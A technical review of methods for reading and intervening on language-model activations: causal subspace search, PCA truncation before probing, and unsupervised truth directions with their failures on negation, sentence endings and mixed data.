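A direction can help a classifier, for example by cancelling noise, without affecting what the model does next. To find out which dimensions affect the model's output, one has to change the activations and run the remaining layers.

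Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by swapping part of one activation for the same part of another. Let b be the activation from one input, s the activation from a second input that differs in the property of interest, and U a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The swap replaces b with

b′ = b + UUᵀ(s − b)

This copies the k coordinates from s and keeps the rest of b. If the subspace carries the property, the model's output should change accordingly. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains one-dimensional subspaces this way, adjusting the direction until the swap produces the predicted change in the model's next word. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the standard method requires a manual search over k, though a variant learns k together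 with the directions.

Cho and colleagues report that DAS finds at most five causal dimensions for correctness. But they applied it to stored activations and trained the swap to flip a classifier's prediction instead of the language model's output. They never ran the language model on the altered activations, so the result describes another trained readout and doesn't show that the model uses those dimensions.

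As a readout, this method has nearly the same AUROC with one dimension as with 32, falling from 0.751 to 0.735 for GPT-2 and from 0.909 to 0.894 for Qwen2-7B. In all five models tested, one dimension comes within 0.011 of the best score. With 32 dimensions on GPT-2, this method scores 0.735 and PLS scores 0.621, so much of the fall after the peak in the PLS sweep disappears with a different way of fitting.

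In a steering experiment, Cho and colleagues added a learned direction to the activations of six models as they answered 617 questions. The error rate changed by 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points between the two ends of the steering range, and in every model the effect exceeded that of a perpendicular direction by at least 4 points. One direction therefore affects the answers, but the experiment can't show how many others do.

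### Running the model on a few dimensions

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, tested directly how few dimensions a model needs for a task. Their method searches for a "minimal viable subspace", the smallest subspace that preserves performance when the model loses everything outside it. At one layer, they replace the activation h at every token position with

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

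where μ is the average activation on neutral text. The remaining layers then run normally. Training adjusts U to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original ones, which requires no labels, and a search over k finds the smallest rank that works. Kean and Boix-Adsera measure success by chance-corrected accuracy, the same kind of scale as chance-corrected retention.

The task was to judge whether a short logical argument was valid, answering "1" for valid and "2" for invalid. Two of 4,096 dimensions were enough in Qwen3-8B at layer 22, and one of 3,840 was enough in Gemma-4-12B at layer 21. The table averages the results for the two models.

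| Intervention | New content | New phrasings and invented words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Keep only the subspace | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Remove only the subspace | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.51 |

Keeping only the subspace severely impaired factual knowledge, working memory and arithmetic, while removing it left them largely intact. Performance on a multi-step deduction task declined under both interventions.

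The required rank generally fell with depth, which is a reason for caution in calling the subspace "core machinery for logic". In Qwen3-8B, probes could read an argument's validity almost perfectly by layer 21, one layer before the two-dimensional subspace. By then the model may have largely worked out the answer, and passing on a yes or no takes only one dimension. In the last layer tested in Qwen3-8B, the subspace seems to carry the choice between the symbols "1" and "2". Removing it there reduced accuracy on unrelated factual questions to zero when the answers were "1" and "2", but did not affect accuracy on the same questions when the answers were "A" and "B".

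The rank found is also an upper bound, because the search can miss a smaller subspace or fail even when the rank is large enough. In Qwen3-8B, one coordinate accounts for 99.98 per cent of the variance from layer 6 onwards, and training stalled in several layers. When Kean and Boix-Adsera fixed two large coordinates inside the subspace at layer 6 and counted them towards its rank, the mismatch with the original output fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034.

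Causal subspaces are not always small. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) selects a subspace of 1,180 dimensions for concepts in Llama-3.1 70B. Transplanting larger subspaces restored more of the model's performance, up to 2,048 dimensions, the largest size tested. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searches for the carried digit in addition, using a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace. In two versions of a model, it selected just over half of all the dimensions, but swapping them produced the predicted answer on only 1.6 and 12.5 per cent of held-out problems.

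## Principal components: keeping variance is not keeping signal

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses its directions without using the labels, unlike partial least squares. Researchers often run it before fitting a probe and keep the first 10 or 64 components, because these hold most of the variance. But much of that variance can be unrelated to the label, and the classes can differ along a direction with very little variance.

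### What PCA keeps

Let T be the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes pooled. The first principal component is the unit vector u with the largest variance uᵀTu, and each later component has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. If λⱼ is the variance along component j, the first k components explain this share of the total:

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

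The total covariance combines the scatter within the classes with the gap between them:

T = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ

As before, π is the share of positives. PCA uses only the sum of the between-class and within-class variance, so it can't distinguish a direction along which the classes are far apart from one along which each class is widely scattered.

Keeping only the component with the most variance can discard the better readout. In the first section's two-coordinate example, with classes of equal size, the first component explains 86 per cent of the variance and has an AUROC of 0.66, while the second explains the other 14 per cent and has an AUROC of 0.84.

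A high explained variance can also come from a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in layers 3 to 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, the first component holds 87 to 93 per cent of the variance, compared with 4 to 5 per cent in untrained copies. After the final normalisation step, the first component holds 6 per cent. A rule such as "keep 90 per cent of the variance" would therefore keep one component in some layers and a great many in the final output.

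### Truth directions with little variance

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation at the final token. For layer 25, they compared the variance along the probe's weight vector with the variance along the perpendicular direction that had the most variance.

| Statements | Probe's direction | Largest perpendicular direction |
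|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |
| One fact about a city | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| One negated fact | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting among five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |

For arithmetic, the probe's direction carries 0.5 to 1.0 per cent of the variance, while the perpendicular direction with the most variance carries 28 to 36 per cent. This is partly because the signal is weak. True and false equations with two or three operations overlap heavily even along the probe's direction. But equations with one operation do separate, and the probe for the counting task has an AUROC of 0.82 on 1.1 per cent of the variance. For simple facts, the probe's direction is among those with the most variance, so PCA would probably keep much of that signal.

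A trained probe also tends to avoid noisy directions, which lowers the variance along its weight vector. In the two-coordinate example, the Fisher direction carries 17 per cent of the variance and the difference of means carries 56 per cent, although both read the same class difference. A direction with 1 per cent of the variance still has about 40 times the average for 4,096 dimensions. The table therefore shows that the directions with the most variance need not be the useful ones. It does not show how many components a probe can lose before its score falls, which would require varying the number of components.

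### Rhetorical questions: the cut that spared the difference of means

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* keeps 64 principal components for all its main comparisons. Its probes distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine requests for information in two datasets, one from Twitter with 3,200 training examples and one from Reddit with 384. Cutting the activation to 64 components changed the AUROC of the difference-of-means probe by less than one percentage point at every layer. The paper then uses the same cut for logistic regression and a support vector machine, arguing that component 64 and every later one each explain well below 1 per cent of the variance.

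The result for the difference of means doesn't justify dropping low-variance components when using the Fisher direction. Suppose the noise in different components is uncorrelated within each class. Let δⱼ be the gap between the class means along component j, vⱼ the within-class variance and λⱼ the total variance. The difference of means weights component j by δⱼ. For classes of equal size, δⱼ² is at most 4λⱼ, so a component with little total variance also has a small gap and hardly affects the score. The Fisher direction weights component j by δⱼ/vⱼ, and the component adds δⱼ²/vⱼ to the squared SNR, an amount that can be large however small the total variance is.

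Suppose the class means differ by 10 along one coordinate, where the standard deviation is 10, and by 0.2 along another, where the standard deviation is 0.1. The first principal component lies almost exactly along the first coordinate and explains 99.98 per cent of the variance.

| Readout | AUROC with both components | AUROC with the first only |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.76 | 0.76 |
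| Fisher direction | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Dropping the second component does not hurt the difference of means, because it does not use that component. A trained probe would lose most of its advantage over the difference of means.

Another gap in the variance argument is that components that each explain very little variance can explain a lot together. For example, 300 components that each explain 0.1 per cent of the variance explain 30 per cent in total.

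With 64 components, the trained probes reached AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter data, where the difference of means reached about 0.8. On the Reddit data, they were only slightly better than the difference of means. The reduction to 64 components may have removed directions that the trained probes needed. Alternatively, 384 examples may have been too few to find a better direction, in which case the reduction could even have helped. A regularised logistic regression on the full activation would show which explanation is right, but the paper gives a full-activation comparison only for the difference of means.

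*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) varied the number of components for trained probes from 4 to 64, and its best accuracies stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. This is reasonable evidence that the default of 16 didn't drive the results, but it doesn't show whether components beyond the 64th carry signal. A 5-point difference can also matter, because a fall from 95 to 90 per cent accuracy doubles the errors.

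### Tree structure: more signal in the smaller components

Components that add little variance carry signal about tree structure. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the shortest path between nodes of a small binary tree. They recorded the activations at the node labels in each model's answer and trained two linear probes on them. One predicts a node's depth. The other projects the activations into at most five dimensions, where the distance between two nodes should match the number of steps between them in the tree.

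Dawes and colleagues first reduced the activations to ten principal components, which explained about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers. In the largest reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.37 with the true depths, even at the best layer. Probe correlations rose sharply when the researchers increased the number of components from 10 to 50. In most layers, the 40 extra components together held at most about a tenth of the variance, so a researcher relying on explained variance would have left them out.

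Dawes and colleagues kept ten components anyway because of the results of an intervention. They took the six dimensions that the two probes had found, deleted them from the model's activations, and measured how far the model's output scores moved. The deletion moved the scores much less with 50 components than with ten. They conclude that the extra directions matter less to the model's output and that a larger subspace mixes task structure with noise, which makes the intervention less targeted.

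The amount of variance deleted could also explain this result. With ten components, the six deleted dimensions must lie within a space that holds 90 per cent of the variance, so deleting them removes a large part of the activation. With 50, the probes can use directions with little variance, and deleting six of those disturbs the model less. Deleting the six largest components of the node activations changed the output scores more than deleting the probes' dimensions did, although PCA finds these components without any information about the tree. The study also deleted six random dimensions, but these would hold very little of the variance in a model with thousands of dimensions. A fairer control would delete random dimensions with the same variance as the probes' dimensions.

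Keeping ten components therefore suits an experiment that tries to change the model's behaviour, but it discards signal when the goal is to read out the tree.

### When fewer components help

Discarding components can also improve a probe, because each one it keeps adds a weight to estimate. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, work out this trade-off for a simple model. PCA finds the first m components from unlabelled data, and least-squares regression then predicts a numerical target from those components with n labelled examples. The expected squared distance between the fitted weights and the true weights w* is

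E = ‖w*‖²(M + K) + [min(γ, 1) / |γ − 1|] · (‖w*‖²U + s²), with γ = m/n

M is the share of the true signal that the fitted weights miss. K is an error from leakage, which occurs when a discarded component is correlated with the kept ones and the regression wrongly attributes its effect to them. U is the remaining discarded signal, which acts as extra noise, and s² is the variance of the label noise. The fraction in square brackets grows without limit as m approaches n, where the regression has one weight per example and fits all the noise.

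The formula becomes simpler if m is below n and PCA has unlimited unlabelled data from the same distribution. The leakage then disappears, and the expected squared error on a new example is

(L + s²) / (1 − m/n)

where L is the part of the target's variance that depends on the discarded components. Keeping more components lowers L but also lowers the denominator. Suppose that L is 0.5 with 20 components and 0.1 with 100:

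| Labelled examples | Noise variance s² | Error with 20 components | Error with 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.20 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Keeping 20 components works better than keeping 100 when there are few labels and a lot of noise. With more labels or less noise, keeping 100 works better, even though the activations and their variances are the same.

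Njaradi and colleagues analyse a model in which one component has more variance than the rest, which all have equal variance. Each extra component then recovers the same amount of signal. Keeping every component is best once the number of training examples n exceeds p(1 + s²/a), where p is the total number of dimensions, s² is the variance of the label noise, and a is the signal outside the large component. Noisier labels therefore raise this threshold.

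Njaradi and colleagues also tested these predictions on real activations, training probes to classify sentences as positive or negative from the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M. They kept between 2 and 512 components and used between 100 and 67,349 labels. With 2,000 labels, probes on late training checkpoints did best with fewer components. With the largest label sets, accuracy rose steadily with the number of components. With about 100 labels, the best number of components was also high, but it varied between runs.

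To test the effect of noise, Njaradi and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones. When the components came from pretraining text, the best number to keep for sentiment averaged 327 with clean labels and 154 with 80 per cent of them replaced. In Pythia-410M, it fell from 602 to 253, out of 1,024. Averaged over nine language tasks, the best number fell by 40 per cent in the smaller model and 51 per cent in the larger one. It rose for the smallest task, which had 634 training examples, and they attribute this to unstable estimates.

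The task matters at least as much. When the labels were clean and the components came from the task's own text, Pythia-70M did best with an average of 17 components for judging whether a sentence is grammatical and 364 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A single default such as 10 or 64 could not suit both tasks.

### Brain responses: useful directions outside the largest components

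PCA may need many components even when only a few directions are useful. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) predicted people's brain responses to speech from language model activations for the same words. One of their three datasets has recordings from 1,330 electrodes in nine people who listened to a 30-minute podcast.

Paris and Finn compared PCA with reduced-rank regression, which chooses directions by how well they predict the responses. This method first fits an ordinary regularised regression from the activations X to all the responses Y, giving a weight matrix W and predictions Ŷ = XW. It then finds the k patterns across electrodes that account for most of the variation in Ŷ. If the columns of V hold these patterns, the columns of WV are the k directions in activation space that produce them. Paris and Finn then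 projected the activations onto these directions and fitted a new regression.

For each method, they looked for the smallest number of dimensions that gave at least 99 per cent of its best held-out performance. To keep a few good electrodes from skewing the result, they required this at five percentiles across recording sites, from the 10th to the 90th. Reduced-rank regression needed 20 dimensions on average for the podcast data, while PCA generally needed hundreds. Reduced-rank regression also often beat regression on the full activation, but PCA did not.

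Reduced-rank regression has an advantage here because it uses the responses to choose its directions, as partial least squares uses labels. When Paris and Finn learned these directions from all participants but one, they still needed only tens of dimensions to predict the remaining person's responses, so the directions don't just fit one person's noise.

The figure of 20 has no direct equivalent for a yes-or-no probe. With a single output, W has one column, so reduced-rank regression returns the full regression's direction and needs only one dimension. The comparison with PCA still applies. A readout may need only a few directions, but if they combine many small components, PCA has to keep hundreds of components to include them.

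### Choosing the number of components

Truncation discards useful signal when the classes differ along low-variance components and there are enough labels to estimate the weights on those components. It helps when labels are scarce or noisy and most of the signal lies in the high-variance components. An L2 penalty also suppresses low-variance components, but more gradually. In a regression with squared error, it multiplies the unpenalised weight on a component with variance λ by λ/(λ + κ), where κ grows with the penalty. Components with variance well above κ keep nearly all of their weight and those well below κ lose most of theirs, whereas truncation multiplies each weight by 1 or 0.

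A well-chosen penalty can therefore make truncation unnecessary. In the theory of Njaradi and colleagues, a stronger penalty narrows the conditions under which discarding components helps. Their sentiment probes had only a weak penalty, so a probe on all the components with a well-chosen penalty might have matched the truncated probes.

They also chose the best number of components on the same 872 validation sentences they used to report accuracy. They found that PCA consistently matched or beat the full activation, but the full activation was one of the 14 sizes they tried, so the best score couldn't be lower than the full activation's. At 80 per cent accuracy, the standard error on 872 sentences is about 1.4 percentage points. If all 14 sizes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 82.3 per cent on average. The real inflation is smaller because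 all sizes are tested on the same sentences, but it always favours truncation.

To avoid this, one can fit PCA on the training examples, choose the number of components and the penalty together by cross-validation within them, and then score the test set once. The full activation should be among the options. One has to choose again for each task and label count, and the number of components that works best within one dataset may not be best for transfer to another.

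## True and false statements: an axis found without training

Principal component analysis can find a good readout without labels when applied to suitable vectors. Two sentences that differ only in the word that makes one true and the other false share their topic and format, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses the dominant direction of many such differences as a truth axis and compares it with a trained probe.

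### Earlier truth directions

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no truth labels. Each yes-or-no question is completed once with "Yes" and once with "No", so exactly one of the two texts is true. CCS trains a linear probe to give the two texts confident probabilities that add up to 1. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the model's activations for the two texts in each pair and projects these differences onto their first principal component. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, its accuracy was 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 for CCS and 83.7 for a supervised probe. The principal component therefore retained 60 per cent of the supervised probe's accuracy above chance.

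Neither unlabelled method shows which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two labellings was more accurate on each test set. This would turn an accuracy of 8 per cent into 92, so it hides any case in which a direction swaps true and false.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about cities separate in one direction in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, while their negated versions separate in the opposite direction. Over later layers, the two directions become perpendicular and then align. A probe that detects likely text would also reverse on negated statements. In LLaMA-2-70B, the probability of a city statement correlates with its truth at 0.85, but the correlation for negated statements is −0.63, because "France" is a likely but false ending for "The city of Paris is not in".

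Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversals with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement on topic i as

a = μᵢ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μᵢ is the topic's average activation, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but towards the false ones when they are negated.

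Subtracting the false activation from the true one gives 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A difference of means from affirmative statements alone therefore points along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between the class means along this direction is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The readout reverses whenever t_P is longer than t_G. Although the truth signal spans two dimensions, one direction is still enough to read both kinds of statement if it has a component along t_G and is perpendicular to t_P.

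Bürger and colleagues used this analysis to build a two-dimensional readout. It uses the projection onto t_G and a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, so each kind can have its own threshold. On topics left out of training, the readout was 93.9 per cent accurate on LLaMA3-8B, compared with 94.5 per cent for logistic regression on all 4,096 dimensions, so it kept 99 per cent of the full probe's accuracy above chance. It did better than the full probe on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from training, at 75.1 per cent against 70.2. For lies the model told in role-play scenarios, an early version of the paper reports 95 per cent against 79. The abstract of the published version reports only 82 per cent for the two-dimensional method on real-world lies, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

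### The dominant direction of the differences

Vicidomini uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." and records the activation at the last token of each sentence. The difference for pair i, true minus false, is dᵢ. These differences form the rows of a matrix, and a singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks the matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of it each accounts for. The first one, v₁, is the truth axis. It is the unit vector v that maximises

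(d₁·v)² + (d₂·v)² + … + (dₙ·v)²

Swapping the labels in pair i replaces dᵢ with −dᵢ. Since (−dᵢ·v)² = (dᵢ·v)², the swap doesn't change the sum for any v, so the axis stays the same. The sign of the axis is undetermined because v and −v give the same sum.

The difference of means is the average of the dᵢ, so it does depend on the labels. The two directions are related, since the sum above equals n times

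(δ·v)² + the variance of dᵢ·v across pairs

where δ is the difference of means. If all pairs differ in much the same way, the first term dominates and the axis lies close to the difference of means. If the pairs differ in conflicting ways, the second term can dominate, and the axis then follows the disagreement between pairs instead of what they have in common.

Pairs with long difference vectors also have more influence on the axis. Vicidomini tested whether this mattered in four models by scaling all the differences to the same length. The new axes had cosines of 0.966 to 0.984 with the old ones, and the AUROC rose by at most 0.016, so a few long vectors were not responsible for the results in those models.

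### Where labels still enter

The axis depends on labels more than the algebra suggests. Whoever writes the pairs must know which completion is true, because two false sentences would not form a useful pair. Fixing the sign of the axis takes one bit of supervision, and Vicidomini sets it so that true training sentences score higher. Choosing the layer also takes labels, since the procedure computes an axis at every layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC, which is calculated by comparing the scores with the labels.

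Vicidomini acknowledges that writing the pairs is supervised, and says that the rest of the pipeline uses labels only to set the axis's sign and for evaluation. However, the choice of layer also uses labels.

Anyone who has written such pairs already has the labels, and could average the differences instead of decomposing them. Not needing labels is more useful for pairs like those of Burns and colleagues, where the format guarantees that one text is true and the other false, but doesn't show which.

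### Testing the search over layers

Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main model in the study, has 28 layers plus the initial embeddings, which gives 29 places to look for an axis. The best of 29 will usually score above 0.5 even if none of them contains a signal. To measure this effect, Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels "true" and "false" within pairs and reran the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer. Both sentences of a pair stayed in the same cross-validation fold, so a test sentence's partner, which shares its topic, was never in the training set.

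After 200 repetitions on 45 curated pairs of common facts, the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.588 with random labels, and 5 per cent of the runs exceeded 0.664. With the real labels it was 0.938. The p-value is

(1 + number of random runs that match or beat the real score) / (1 + number of random runs)

No random run reached 0.938, so p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

Swapping labels doesn't change any axis, so these random runs vary only the sign, the choice of layer and the scoring. A similar test for a trained probe would require refitting the probe on each run.

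The test shows that the search over layers can't explain the result, but it doesn't measure the strength of the signal. The smallest p-value possible with 200 runs is 0.005, and all three datasets in the next table have that value, although their AUROCs range from 0.638 to 0.938.

### Does the axis capture less when the model knows less?

Vicidomini compared the axis with a regularised logistic regression at layer 16, where the axis performed best. CounterFact contains facts with true and false completions. Many of the facts are obscure, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure. The third dataset mixes CounterFact with TruthfulQA. The last two columns give the published AUROCs after the earlier conversions.

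| Dataset | Pairs | Axis | Probe | Chance-corrected retention | Share of probe's SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 90% | 67% |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 82% | 77% |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 40% | 35% |

The model can complete the curated facts correctly, but it gave the right answer to only 64 of 200 CounterFact prompts, a "know-rate" of 32 per cent. The gap between probe and axis is 0.051 on the curated facts and 0.062 on CounterFact. Vicidomini infers that the signal lies mostly along one direction when the model can complete a fact correctly and spreads across more directions when it can't.

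Whether the axis retains less of the probe's signal on CounterFact than on the curated facts depends on the measure. Chance-corrected retention falls from 90 per cent on the curated facts to 82 per cent on CounterFact, as the theory predicts, but the share of the SNR rises from 67 to 77 per cent. On the curated facts, the axis misranks 6.2 per cent of true–false comparisons, more than five times the probe's 1.1 per cent. On CounterFact, it misranks 20.8 per cent, about 1.4 times the probe's 14.6 per cent.

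The reversed order isn't reliable either. With 45 examples per class, the probe's AUROC of 0.989 has a standard error of about 0.011. If the AUROC were one standard error lower, at 0.978, the axis would have 76 per cent of the probe's SNR on the curated facts, almost the same as on CounterFact. So we can't tell from these two datasets whether knowledge matters.

Vicidomini also measured the gap on CounterFact in 14 models and reports that it shrinks within each model family as the know-rate rises. The table shows the four families with more than one model.

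| Model | Know-rate | Axis | Probe | Gap | Share of probe's SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.058 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 | 52% |
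| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 | 61% |
| Granite-1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 | 48% |
| Granite-3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 | 66% |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 | 97% |

The raw gaps only partly support the claim, because the gap grows from Qwen2.5-0.5B to 1.5B and from the smaller Granite model to the larger, even though the know-rate rises in both cases. The SNR ratio supports the claim better here, although it undermined the comparison between datasets. It rises with the know-rate in the Qwen and Llama families and is almost flat in Granite.

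Gemma is the clearest exception. Its know-rate fell by about one percentage point after instruction tuning, well within the sampling error for 200 prompts, but the axis's share of the probe's SNR rose from 66 to 97 per cent, so something other than knowledge must have caused the rise. Across all 14 models, the know-rate and the SNR ratio correlate at only about 0.14. This is weak evidence against the theory, because families differ in how they complete prompts, which makes their know-rates hard to compare.

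Within a family, the models that complete more facts correctly also tend to be larger or to have been trained differently. A cleaner test would split CounterFact by whether a single model completes each fact correctly, then compare the axis and the probe on equal numbers of facts from each group.

### Mixed material

On the mixture, the axis retains only 40 per cent of the probe's AUROC above chance and 35 per cent of its SNR, so the loss is large on either scale. The probe's weight vector is also a single direction, and it reaches 0.841 on the same sentences, so a good direction for the mixture exists but the SVD doesn't find it. This conflicts with Vicidomini's explanation that a single direction has to serve all the material at once, while the probe "is free to combine directions".

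A single direction can also work on varied material. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained one linear probe on several kinds of truth and lying together. It did about as well on each kind as the best probe for that kind, even though probes trained on one kind often failed on others.

The SVD may have missed the good direction because the pairs in the mixture differ in conflicting ways. In an earlier analysis, Vicidomini pooled pairs from eight types of fact in a Qwen model. The pooled axis had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for just one type, the continent a place belongs to, which pointed partly against the axes for facts about languages. Those sentences had no final full stop, which changes the axis, as described below. A later analysis fitted separate axes to 33 types of fact. The similarities between these axes followed much the same pattern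 across models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise, so the differences between types are not just estimation error.

Topic noise may also contribute. Subtracting within pairs removes the topic when fitting the axis, but AUROC compares true sentences on one topic with false sentences on another. The topic then adds noise to the scores, and the axis can't correct for it because the within-pair differences contain no information about the topic. The probe trains on individual activations and can learn to cancel this noise, as the Fisher direction does. Mixing two datasets with different formats adds more noise. Scoring the difference of means on the same sentences would help separate the two explanations, since it also ignores topic noise but doesn't depend on the variance between pairs.

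Some of the loss may come from TruthfulQA itself rather than from mixing. In a separate analysis at the same layer, the axis had an AUROC of only 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone. The study gives no probe score for that dataset, so we don't know how large the gap between the axis and the probe was before mixing.

### Negated sentences

All the pairs so far were affirmative. To test negation, Vicidomini wrote each fact in four versions, true and false, with and without "not". An axis fitted on affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. Reversing its sign would give 0.921, so the axis still separates true from false negated sentences, but it usually scores the false ones higher. The general direction t_G, estimated with labels from both kinds of sentence, had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated sentences.

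The usual remedy for a supervised probe is to train it on both affirmative and negated sentences, but using both kinds doesn't fix the SVD. Averaging the differences over both kinds cancels t_P and leaves t_G. The SVD squares each projection, so t_P doesn't cancel, and the first direction lies closer to whichever of the two is longer. The differences of means for affirmative and negated sentences had a cosine of −0.415, so if those differences are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G. When Vicidomini ran the SVD on a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, the first direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G.

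As Vicidomini says, this is a way to find the polarity-sensitive direction without polarity labels. But that direction would be nearly useless for telling true from false on an even mixture of affirmative and negated sentences, because it classifies the affirmative ones correctly and the negated ones backwards.

The reversal also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied in a related model, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and by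 layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional truth subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reversal was still present at layer 14 of 28, so the stage may come later in some models. Vicidomini had chosen that layer using only affirmative sentences. Including negated sentences in the search would give a reason to avoid layers where they reverse.

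The direction that separates true from false statements can also reverse between statements without "not". Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, both kinds separate along a common direction.

Part of a probe's score may also come from the wording of the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) revisited four probing studies, one of them on truth, and compared their results with predictions made from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely accounted for others.

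*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that, for medical questions, negation and a change of text collection harm truth probes, but switching from formal to informal language does little damage.

### The final full stop

Ending each sentence with a full stop can change whether the axis seems to match the probe. The last token is then the same in both sentences of a pair, so any difference between their activations at that token must come from what the model has carried over from earlier words. At the embedding layer, where the model has not yet carried anything over, the activations are identical and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

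Without the full stop, the last token is part of the answer, such as "star" or "planet". In six models, Vicidomini found that omitting the full stop reduced the mean gap between probe and axis from 0.094 to 0.016. In one model the gap disappeared, and in another the axis scored higher than the probe. Someone who omitted the full stop would conclude that a single untrained axis captures nearly everything the probe does.

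Vicidomini attributes the small gap to the identity of the answer token, which is directly available to the readout when there is no full stop. This is probably only part of the explanation, because at the embedding layer, where the activation contains only the token's identity, the mean AUROC without the full stop was 0.534, barely above chance. In later layers, the activation at the answer may also reflect how well that word fits the preceding text, which is closely related to truth in affirmative sentences. The axes with and without the full stop had a cosine of 0.474, an angle of 62 degrees, so they measure substantially different things.

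Marks and Tegmark had reported a similar problem in *The Geometry of Truth*. When they took activations from the last word instead of the punctuation after it, the largest principal components sometimes grouped statements by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" were grouped together, whether true or false.

### Transfer between tasks

An axis that works on simple facts may fail on statements whose truth the model has to compute. Poulis and colleagues tested this with trained probes, using statements about cities and arithmetic equations of increasing difficulty. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on single city facts transferred well to negated facts and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but poorly to statements that require counting.

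Training on an apparently similar task didn't help. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The first probe retained 22 per cent of the second's AUROC above chance. With two cities, the model can check each one without counting, which may explain why the direction didn't transfer. Performance had already dropped for probes trained and tested on lists of three.

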